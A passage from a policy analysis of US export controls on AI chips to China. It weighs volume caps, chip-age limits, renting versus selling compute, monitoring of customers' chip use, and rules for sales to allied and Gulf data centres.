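The January 2026 volume cap, set as a share of American purchases, suits someone who cares about the ratio between the two countries' compute. Someone who thinks building AGI takes a few million chips would want a fixed limit instead. Either cap should keep some Chinese developers on CUDA if Huang is right about lock-in and Beijing allows the imports.

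One option is to allow exports of only older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's leading family, Rubin, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. An age limit is weak without a cap on numbers, because buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The same limit also allows stronger chips as Nvidia releases new ones. When Nvidia replaces Rubin, Blackwell will be two generations behind, and an official applying the same standard would have to allow it. That could happen around the time Anthropic expects transformative AI.

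Renting out chips gives Washington more room to change its policy than selling them does. If 100,000 chips last five years, selling them provides 500,000 chip-years of computing. Renting them out and ending the arrangement after one year provides only 100,000. A Chinese developer could still finish training a model in that year, so renting is safer for inference than for training.

Someone also has to check what the customers do with the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can verify how buyers use chips after a sale, but provide no way to do it. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule show who is renting but not what they are training. BIS could also require operators to monitor rentals as a condition of approval.

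**Sales to allies.** According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the same rule does not ban American chips in allied data centres. The National Law Review reports that suppliers must warn buyers that they will need permission to later provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If the courts accept this, Washington will keep some control over chips in Malaysia or Japan after delivery, which it could hardly enforce in Shanghai.

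This combination works in more of the eight worlds than the other three compromises do. It denies China chips, as World 1 requires, and spreads American technology, as Worlds 7 and 8 require, while World 5 requires both. It would be a poor choice if China could soon make enough good chips of its own, or if losing Chinese customers did as much harm as Huang says.

Sullivan would also limit how many chips American companies sell to the Gulf, even to buyers with good security. He wants most of the computing power for American AI to stay in the United States, so that the country does not come to depend on the Middle East for compute as it once did for oil.
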